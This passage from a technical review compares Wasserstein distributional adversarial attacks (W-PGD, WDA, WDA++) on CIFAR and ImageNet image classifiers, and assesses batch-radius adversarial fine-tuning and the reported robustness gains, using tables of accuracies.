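We can use the allocation rule to check W-PGD without running a new attack. Bai and colleagues do not report this check, but we can calculate it from their tables. One model they list, a WideResNet-28-10 by Wang and co-authors, has an accuracy of 92.44% on clean images. Under pointwise l_∞ attacks, its accuracy is 88.40% at radius 2/255, 83.10% at 4/255 and 67.31% at 8/255. So moving images by at most 2/255 can flip the classification of at least 4.04% of the test set, moving them by at most 4/255 can flip another 5.30%, and moving them by at most 8/255 can flip another 15.79%.

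With distances in units of 1/255 and p = 2, flipping all of these images costs no more than

0.0404 × 4 + 0.0530 × 16 + 0.1579 × 64 = 11.1.

An adversary with a radius of 4/255 has a budget of 16, so it can reduce accuracy to 67.31% with about 30% of its budget left. W-PGD at that radius reduces accuracy only to 71.42%, which is at least 4.1 percentage points short of the largest possible reduction.

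The same calculation works for other networks in the tables. In each row below, the AutoAttack accuracy at 8/255 is an upper limit on the true accuracy for p = 2 at 4/255. The last column shows how far the accuracy under W-PGD exceeds this limit.

| Network | Clean | AutoAttack, 8/255 | W-PGD, 8/255 | W-PGD, 4/255 | Points missed at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang 2023, WideResNet-70-16 | 93.26% | 70.69% | 55.17% | 73.95% | at least 3.3 |
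| Wang 2023, WideResNet-28-10 | 92.44% | 67.31% | 52.03% | 71.42% | at least 4.1 |
| Gowal 2021, WideResNet-70-16 | 88.74% | 66.11% | 59.34% | 73.27% | at least 7.2 |
| Sehwag 2021, ResNeSt-152 | 87.21% | 62.79% | 56.67% | 70.78% | at least 8.0 |
| Chen 2020 | 86.04% | 51.56% | 29.66% | 51.23% | none detected |

The Gowal and Sehwag networks are the most robust of the five under W-PGD at 8/255, although both Wang networks do better under AutoAttack. This reversal may mean that the winner of a pointwise benchmark can lose a distributional one, but it may also come from the attack rather than the networks, because W-PGD misses the most on those same two networks at 4/255. W-PGD scores are therefore a poor basis for ranking.

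### Splitting every image

Le and colleagues developed their Wasserstein distributional attack (WDA) in two stages. The first version, in *Tight Robustness Certificates*, moves the same share, 1/κ, of every image's mass to an adversarial image and leaves the rest in place. Because only part of the mass moves, it can move further, up to a distance of κ^(1/p)δ if all images have the same limit.

Let F(t) be the share of images that an attack can flip within distance t. A pointwise attack flips F(δ) of the mass, and WDA flips F(κ^(1/p)δ)/κ, so splitting helps only if F grows faster than t^p between the two distances. For Wang's WideResNet-28-10, doubling the distance from 4/255 to 8/255 raises F from 9.34% to 25.13%, a factor of 2.7. At p = 1 and δ = 4/255, WDA reaches 8/255 with κ = 2 and flips 12.6% of the mass, more than the pointwise attack's 9.34%. At p = 2, it needs κ = 4 to reach the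 same distance and flips only 6.3%.

This explains a poor result at p = 2. With κ = 2 and a radius of 8/255, WDA lowers the same network's accuracy to 72.67%. W-PGD lowers it to 52.03% in the same ball, and AutoAttack lowers it to 67.31% in a smaller one. Half of each image's probability mass stays where the network classifies it as before, so accuracy could not fall below 46.22% even if the network misclassified every moved half. The best κ also varies. In Le and colleagues' tests, it was 3 for networks attacked at an l_2 radius of 0.5 and 2 for four networks in a second comparison.

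### Allocating the budget image by image

The improved version, WDA++, gives each image its own κ. It estimates the cost of flipping every image and then applies the greedy rule:

1. Leave the images that the network already misclassifies where they are, at a cost of zero.
2. For every other image, select the wrong labels with the highest scores: five for CIFAR-10, ten for CIFAR-100 and twenty for ImageNet.
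3. At each step, try a move towards each selected label, along the gradient of that label's score minus the correct label's score. Keep the move that produces the largest score difference, and continue until the network changes its answer.
4. Search between the last correctly classified point and the first misclassified one by repeated halving. The distance from the original image to the resulting point is D_i.
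5. Move the images in order of D_i until the budget runs out, splitting the last one if necessary.

In this scheme, κ is 1 for images that move completely and infinite for those that stay, and at most one image has a value in between.

A search along one path may miss a closer misclassified input, so D_i may overestimate the true distance but never underestimates it. If the search overestimates every distance by 10%, the computed accuracy is the exact adversarial accuracy at a radius of δ/1.1. Like W-PGD, WDA++ gives an upper bound on the true adversarial accuracy.

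The following results are for Wang's WideResNet-28-10 at an l_∞ radius of 8/255.

| Attack | Order p | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| none | – | 92.44% |
| AutoAttack | ∞ | 67.31% |
| WDA with κ = 2 | 2 | 72.67% |
| W-PGD with ReDLR | 2 | 52.03% |
| WDA++ | 2 | 36.91% |
| WDA++ | 1 | 23.81% |

The 43.5-point gap between AutoAttack (67.31%) and WDA++ (23.81%) is a misleading measure of attack strength because WDA++ may move an image by more than 8/255 and AutoAttack may not. Only attacks on the same ball are directly comparable, and at p = 2 WDA++ beats W-PGD by 15.1 points. Accuracy under WDA++ drops a further 13.1 points from p = 2 to p = 1 because the ball is larger. The 15.3-point difference between AutoAttack and W-PGD reflects both the ball and the attack, since the larger ball lowers the accuracy that an ideal attack would find, but W-PGD falls well short of that ideal.

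The accuracies also give an estimate of how far the flipped images move if WDA++ uses its whole budget. At p = 2, it flips 55.5% of the mass, so the root mean square displacement of the flipped images is (8/255)/√0.555 ≈ 10.7/255. At p = 1, it flips 68.6%, and the flipped images move by 11.7/255 on average.

Because the worst-case error rate is concave, λ is at most the increase in the error rate divided by the cost budget. For the distances that WDA++ finds, this bound is 564 at p = 2 and 21.9 at p = 1, with pixels between 0 and 1. Computing λ exactly would require the distance of the last image that the attack moves.

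### Separating the search from the allocation

In the 2026 revision of their work, *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error*, Le and co-authors use the name WDA for a more general method. It first collects candidate points for every image, from any attack or several, and always includes the original image. It then chooses how much mass to send to each candidate. Let w_ij be the mass that moves from image i to its candidate j, d_ij the distance between them and J_ij the loss at the candidate. The method solves the linear programme

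maximise Σ w_ij J_ij, subject to Σ_j w_ij = 1/N for every i, and Σ w_ij d_ij^p ≤ δ^p.

If each image has one misclassified candidate and the loss is the error indicator, the programme's solution is the greedy allocation of WDA++. The programme also handles several candidates per image and other losses. As in the exact problem, some optimal solution splits the mass of at most one image. The dual variable of the budget constraint is λ for the problem restricted to these candidates, and standard solvers return it with the solution.

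Le and colleagues pair the programme with a new search for nearby misclassified images. The search follows a separate path towards each of the highest-scoring wrong labels, takes up to 16 steps of length δ/4, and finishes with eight halvings. The next table compares it with two other sources of candidates on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 with a clean accuracy of 84.59%. The radius is 8/255 in the l_∞ norm, and every accuracy comes from the best allocation among the available candidates.

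| Source of candidates | p = 1 | p = 2 | p = ∞ | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New search | 12.89% | 25.19% | 58.54% | 4 |
| W-PGD | 18.39% | 31.42% | 62.28% | 5 |
| AutoAttack | 18.93% | 34.96% | 55.54% | 104 |

AutoAttack is 3 points stronger than the new search at p = ∞ but almost 10 points weaker at p = 2. AutoAttack looks for any misclassified image within the radius and does not try to find a closer one. When images share a distance budget, as they do at p = 2, distance not used on one image can be used on another, so the new search benefits from looking for images close to the decision boundary.

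In its original form, W-PGD moves each image all the way to the point that the attack returns, which leaves this network with an accuracy of 46.71% at p = 2. WDA lowers the accuracy to 31.42%. This 15.3-point improvement comes only partly from the allocation, because WDA also uses the results of a second run at four times the radius and moves misclassified points back towards the boundary by repeated halving. In a separate test on four attacks and three datasets, adding the halved points lowered the mean accuracy by 3 to 20 points at p = 1 and p = 2. A large part of W-PGD's weakness may therefore be that it moves images further than necessary.

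The advantage of the new search holds across more networks, with ten for CIFAR-10, four for CIFAR-100 and four for ImageNet, where the radius is 4/255. At p = 2, the new search gives mean accuracies of 29.52%, 9.08% and 17.71% respectively, 4 to 7 points below the best of four other attacks on each dataset. All the attacks use the same linear programme, so the difference comes from the candidates.

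Bai and colleagues restrict pixel values to between 0 and 1, but the pseudocode of the new search has no step that enforces this restriction. If the code that produced the tables does not enforce it either, some of the perturbed inputs are not valid images, and the new search has an unfair advantage over W-PGD.

### Benchmarks that maximise cross-entropy

The linear programme can maximise cross-entropy as easily as the error rate, so one can check whether the choice of loss affects the comparison between networks. On CIFAR-10, Le and colleagues find pairs of trained networks whose ranking under one loss is reversed under the other, with the same candidate points used for both. They also prove that, for every positive radius and every order p, there are a dataset and two classifiers such that the first has no errors under attack and the second has an error rate arbitrarily close to 100%, yet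 the second has the lower worst-case cross-entropy.

This happens because a correctly classified image can still have a high cross-entropy. With ten labels, if the correct label scores barely higher than nine equally scored alternatives, the loss is close to log 10, or 2.30. A misclassified image can have a loss as low as 0.69, as noted in the previous section. A classifier that is always right but never confident can therefore have a higher cross-entropy than one that is nearly always wrong by a small margin. The theorem allows any measurable scoring function, so it does not show how often trained networks behave like this. A benchmark can avoid the problem by choosing the allocation that maximises the error rate directly.

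### When the radius is too large for the test

With p = 1, WDA with W-PGD candidates reduces accuracy to 0.00% for one ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 at 8/255 and another on ImageNet at 4/255, so the budget is enough to flip essentially every image. Beyond the radius at which this first happens, λ is zero, and all networks past that point get the same score, however much they differ at smaller radii.

The new search leaves 2.03% and 1.30% of the images correctly classified in these two cases. Its 16 steps of δ/4 cannot move an image further than 4δ, so it probably finds no candidates for the images furthest from the decision boundary. This hardly matters at p = 2, where flipping such an image usually takes too much of the budget. At p = 1, the limit can make a network look slightly more robust than it is. A comparison at p = 1 would be more informative at a smaller radius, where the attack would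 use up its budget before it ran out of images to flip.

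## Training against distributional attacks one batch at a time

A distributional attack divides one budget among all the images, but stochastic training changes the weights after every batch. A batch's share of the budget depends on how steep its loss is compared with the rest of the dataset, which can't be computed from the batch alone. Attacking the whole training set before every update would solve this but take much more computation. With 40,000 images and 20 attack steps, one such attack takes 800,000 gradient evaluations. At 512 images per batch, a pass through the data has 79 updates, so the attacks would take 63 million evaluations per pass, compared with 800,000 if each update attacked only its own batch.

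In 2023, Bai and colleagues sketched a scheme that requires less computation. It moves each training image by one gradient-scaled step, using the Υ of the network from the previous pass, and trains on the moved images. They did not test it. In 2025, Bai and co-authors proposed a multi-step attack that gives each batch its own radius, and tested it on CIFAR-10.

### A radius for each batch

At order 2, the gradient-scaled attack moves an image with gradient norm ‖g‖_∗ by δ‖g‖_∗/Υ. Taking the root mean square over a batch B gives the batch's radius,

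δ_B = δΥ_B/Υ,

where Υ_B is the root mean square gradient norm within the batch. For other orders the same calculation gives δ(Υ_B/Υ)^(q−1). At p = ∞ the exponent is zero and every batch gets δ, so pointwise training needs no such bookkeeping.

Each training step works as follows:

1. Draw a batch of 512 images.
2. Estimate Υ on a random 10% of the training set, and update the running value: Υ ← (1 − η)Υ + η × (new estimate).
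3. Compute Υ_B and set the batch's radius to δΥ_B/Υ.
4. Run 20 steps of W-PGD on the batch, pulling the images back whenever they exceed that radius.
5. Update the weights on the original and perturbed images.

Suppose the dataset consists of two equal batches with Υ_B = 1 and Υ_B = 7. Then Υ = √((1 + 49)/2) = 5. At δ = 8/255, the batches get radii of 1.6/255 and 11.2/255. In units of 1/255, the squared radii are 2.56 and 125.44, which average 64 = 8². The squared radii average δ² for any number of equal batches, because the average of Υ_B² is Υ² by definition.

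Giving both batches a radius of 8/255 would also respect the overall budget, but the predicted rise in loss would be 4δ instead of 5δ. Large random batches differ much less than these two. If the squared gradient norms have a standard deviation of twice their mean, Υ_B varies by about 4% between batches of 512, and equal radii would lower the predicted rise by only 0.1%. An estimate of Υ from 4,000 images would have a typical error of 1.6%, which would change every radius by the same percentage. Under these assumptions, giving every batch a radius of δ would work at least as well and require no estimate of Υ. The experiments don't test equal radii, so they don't show how much the batch radii contribute.

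### When the network changes between batches

The two-batch calculation assumes that the weights stay fixed, but training changes them after every batch. Suppose the first update halves all the gradients. The second batch then has Υ_B = 3.5, and the correct Υ is 2.5, so its radius should still be 11.2/255. If the running value is still 5, the batch gets only 5.6/255. The squared radii of the two batches then average about 17/255² instead of 64/255², so the overall radius is about half of what it should be.

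Keeping Υ up to date does not fully solve the problem. If the steep batch comes first, it gets a radius of 11.2/255. Training on it may reduce its Υ_B from 7 to 1. Both batches now have the same steepness, so the second gets 8/255, and the overall radius is 9.7/255. With many batches drawn at random, independently of the current weights, such errors cancel on average, because the expected value of Υ_B² is then Υ² for any network.

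The moving average reduces sampling noise but responds more slowly to changes in Υ. At η = 0.1 it would reduce the 1.6% error to about 0.4%, but ten batches after a sudden change in Υ, 35% of the old error would remain. At η = 1 there is no averaging. Bai and co-authors introduced the average because Υ fluctuated considerably during training. They report that η = 1 always did better, but in their tables for four of the networks, it gave the higher distributional accuracy in only 11 of 16 paired comparisons. It did produce the best result for each of the five networks.

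### Different losses for the attack and the update

The attack maximises the ReDLR loss, which has zero gradient for misclassified images, so the attack saves its budget for images that are still classified correctly. The weight update can't use the same loss, because misclassified images would then contribute nothing to training. It uses the TRADES loss, which adds the cross-entropy on the original image x to β = 6 times the divergence between the predictions for x and the attacked image x'.

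Training can treat x' as fixed during the weight update if x' maximises the loss that the update minimises. With two losses, x' maximises one and the update minimises the other, so the method does not strictly descend on the worst-case value of either. It is a heuristic and needs experimental justification.

### Does the batch attack keep its strength?

Bai and co-authors compared the batch attack with ordinary W-PGD and a pointwise attack on five networks from RobustBench, running each attack for 20 steps. The table gives each network's accuracy under each attack. "Zhang 2019" is the original TRADES network.

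| Network | Pointwise attack | Batch radii, p = 2 | Ordinary W-PGD, p = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang 2019 | 70.61% | 63.99% | 57.56% |
| Chen and Lee 2024 | 76.27% | 68.61% | 61.32% |
| Gowal 2020 | 80.58% | 70.16% | 67.02% |
| Cui 2023 | 90.49% | 76.57% | 76.54% |
| Wang 2023 | 90.64% | 78.19% | 77.21% |

These accuracies are far higher than the test results below, probably because they were measured on training images. The paper calls the batch attack slightly less effective than ordinary W-PGD, which is fair for the Cui and Wang networks. For the first two networks, however, W-PGD lowers accuracy more than the pointwise attack does, and the batch attack achieves only half of that extra drop.

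By the calculation above, splitting the data into random batches of 512 should hardly weaken the attack, so the gaps of 6 to 7 points need another explanation. One possible explanation is error in estimating Υ. In ten independent samples per network, the estimates were closest to the full-dataset value for the Cui and Wang networks, where the batch attack also lost the least strength.

### Fine-tuning five networks

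Bai and co-authors fine-tuned existing robust networks because training from scratch would take far more computation. The five networks were originally trained for between 100 and 2,400 passes, two of them on 20 million synthetic images. Fine-tuning took at most 20 passes through 40,000 CIFAR-10 images. The researchers used the remaining 10,000 training images as a validation set to select the pass with the highest distributional accuracy.

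To limit overfitting, they either replaced each network's last layer with random weights and fine-tuned only that layer, or added a little noise to all the weights and fine-tuned the whole network. These two methods, with learning rates of 0.1 and 0.01 and η of 0.1 and 1, give eight settings per network. The next table gives test accuracy before and after fine-tuning in the best setting, with p = 2 for the distributional attack and δ = 8/255 in the l_∞ norm for both attacks.

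| Network | Extra data in original training | Clean | Pointwise | Distributional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang 2019 | none | 84.92% → 83.71% | 57.05% → 59.99% | 42.99% → 50.53% |
| Chen and Lee 2024 | none | 86.54% → 85.44% | 60.14% → 62.12% | 43.76% → 53.42% |
| Gowal 2020 | external photographs | 89.48% → 85.93% | 66.44% → 63.39% | 50.99% → 52.14% |
| Cui 2023 | 20 million synthetic images | 92.16% → 88.88% | 70.92% → 68.71% | 53.16% → 58.02% |
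| Wang 2023 | 20 million synthetic images | 92.44% → 91.45% | 70.62% → 69.19% | 52.14% → 55.93% |

Distributional accuracy rises for all five networks, by 7.5 and 9.7 points for the two trained only on CIFAR-10 and by 1.2 to 4.9 points for the other three. After fine-tuning, the Chen and Lee network overtakes the original Cui and Wang networks, which used 20 million extra images.

According to the abstract, gains are smaller for networks trained on 20 to 100 million synthetic images. None of these five networks used 100 million, and the Gowal network, whose extra images were real photographs, gained the least. Here, gains are smaller for the networks trained on extra data of any kind, real or synthetic.

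The abstract also says that fine-tuning maintains pointwise robustness. This holds for the first two networks, but the other three lose 1.4 to 3.1 points, as the paper acknowledges in its discussion of limitations. Clean accuracy falls for every network, by 1.0 to 3.6 points.

The choice of setting matters greatly. The following ranges of distributional accuracy each cover four combinations of learning rate and η.

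| Network | Before | Last layer only | All layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang 2019 | 42.99% | 37.91–41.76% | 45.20–50.53% |
| Gowal 2020 | 50.99% | 48.05–50.76% | 39.31–52.14% |
| Cui 2023 | 53.16% | 54.71–58.02% | 18.69–55.48% |
| Wang 2023 | 52.14% | 54.38–55.93% | 23.10–49.00% |

For the Gowal network, seven of the eight settings made distributional accuracy worse. If the researchers chose the best setting by test accuracy, its gain of 1.2 points may be mostly luck. The Cui and Wang networks improved in all four last-layer settings, which is more convincing. Training all their layers at a learning rate of 0.1 reduced even clean accuracy to between 58% and 66%, probably because 40,000 images were too few to rebuild what the networks had learned from 20 million.

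The results also lack a control with twenty more passes of ordinary pointwise TRADES, using the same disturbance and the same selection of the best pass. Those extra passes alone might have produced part of the gain. This is a particular concern for the first two networks, because their pointwise accuracy rose too.

### The same attack trains and tests

W-PGD with ReDLR both creates the training images and measures the result, so a network could learn to resist this attack without moving its decision boundary further from the images. Selection on the validation set doesn't guard against this, because it uses the same attack.

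The 20-step attacks are also mild. Bai and colleagues had earlier tested three of the original networks (Zhang, Gowal and Wang) with stronger ones. AutoAttack lowers their pointwise accuracy by a further 3.3 to 4.0 points. Running W-PGD for 50 steps lowers distributional accuracy by another 2.9 points for Zhang, 2.5 for Gowal and 0.1 for Wang. Gowal's 2.5-point drop is twice what that network gained from fine-tuning.

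WDA++, the image-by-image attack from the previous section, lowers the original Wang network's accuracy by 15 points more than W-PGD does at p = 2. That is four times the gain that fine-tuning appears to bring. The gain may be real, since a weak attack can rank two networks correctly. But I found no test of the fine-tuned networks with AutoAttack, WDA++ or any other stronger attack, so their improvement is provisional.

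### Follow-up work on hedging

In the closest follow-up, which comes from finance, He et al. study networks that trade an asset to offset losses on an option. The first author also worked on the image experiments. They attack the networks by perturbing simulated price paths, using W-PGD and a variant that stores a separate budget and direction for each path and updates both by gradient steps.

On a network trained without attacks, the hedging loss is 1.93. At a radius of 0.1, W-PGD on the prices raises it to 2.44 and the variant raises it to 2.45. At 0.5, they raise it to 7.54 and 8.07. So separating budget from direction strengthens the attack mainly at large radii, at least on this problem. The paper includes no image experiments with the variant.

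Adversarial training helped most when data were scarce. With 5,000 training paths, it cut the average loss on fresh, unperturbed paths from 6.21 to 2.86. With 100,000 paths, adversarial and standard training both reached about 1.95. Gains were also smaller for image classifiers trained with extra data, though the hedging result measures performance on new data rather than under attack. He and colleagues also warn that performance depends on the choice of radius, which may differ between models.

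### A running Υ and a running λ

The batch-radius method and the learned λ of Bui and colleagues both carry one number about the whole dataset from batch to batch. At order 2, an attack with multiplier λ moves a batch by a radius of Υ_B/(2λ), to first order. Substituting the closed-form value λ = Υ/(2δ) gives δΥ_B/Υ, the radius that the batch method assigns. Keeping a running Υ is therefore equivalent to keeping a running λ, up to the constant factor 2δ, as long as the loss is close to linear.

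The two methods can give different attacks when the loss is nonlinear. Take two batches of one image each, with δ = 0.5 and a gradient of 1 for both. After a move of length t, the first image's loss rises by t + t², while the second's rises by t until t = 0.1 and then stays flat. The batch rule gives both a radius of 0.5, and the average loss rises by 0.425. The optimal multiplier, λ ≈ 1.71, moves the first image by 0.7 and the second by only 0.1, and the average loss rises by 0.645. A multiplier lets one batch move farther when another moves less, whereas the batch rule fixes each batch's radius before the attack begins. The difference should be small in large random batches, because each contains a similar mix of images.

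A second difference is that λ rises when an attack exceeds the budget, which weakens the next attack, whereas the update of Υ never compares costs with the budget. If the estimate of Υ is consistently 20% too high, every batch gets a radius 17% too small throughout training. Averaging δ_B² over many batches and comparing the result with δ² would reveal the error. However, a stalled attack can push λ towards zero but cannot distort Υ, which depends only on gradients at the original images.

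Learning λ also takes less computation, because the attack has already computed the transport costs. Estimating Υ on 4,000 images for every batch adds almost 40% to the 10,240 gradient evaluations of a 20-step attack. Bai and co-authors note that a 10% sample would be impractical for much larger synthetic datasets, and suggest subsampling. But the precision of the estimate depends on the number of images in the sample, not on their share of the dataset, so 4,000 images would work about as well for a dataset of 20 million as for one of 40,000. Even this sample may be unnecessary, because each batch already supplies Υ_B², and a running average of these values with η = 0.1 uses the equivalent of about 9,700 images without extra gradient evaluations.

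The update of λ also works at every finite order p, including p = 1, where the batch formula fails because its exponent is infinite. At p = 1, Υ becomes the largest gradient norm in the dataset, which a sample can easily miss.

The theory for updating λ jointly is also more developed. *First-Order Methods for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Constrained Optimization* (2026) treats λ and the decision variables together in a smoothed version of the dual. It proves that the expected gap to the optimal value shrinks in proportion to 1/∛t after t steps, so halving the gap takes about eight times as many steps. Its upper limit on λ has the same form as Le and Malick's, 2F/(r − m), with m = L_cσ²d, where σ² is the variance of the smoothing noise, d is the number of input dimensions and L_c is a constant of the transport cost. The limit holds only if the budget exceeds m. For CIFAR-10, d is 3,072,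 so with L_c = 1 and a budget of 0.25, σ would have to stay below 0.009. One also can't expect a guarantee of reaching the optimal value for a deep network.

No experiment appears to compare a running Υ with a running λ directly, and the published results cannot substitute for one because their setups differ. Bui and colleagues train from scratch at order 1 and report accuracy under pointwise attacks, while Bai and colleagues fine-tune at order 2 and select their networks by distributional accuracy. A fair test would start both methods from the same network, use the same order, losses and number of passes, and add a third run that gives every batch the plain radius δ. It would then evaluate all three resulting networks with an attack that neither method uses in training.
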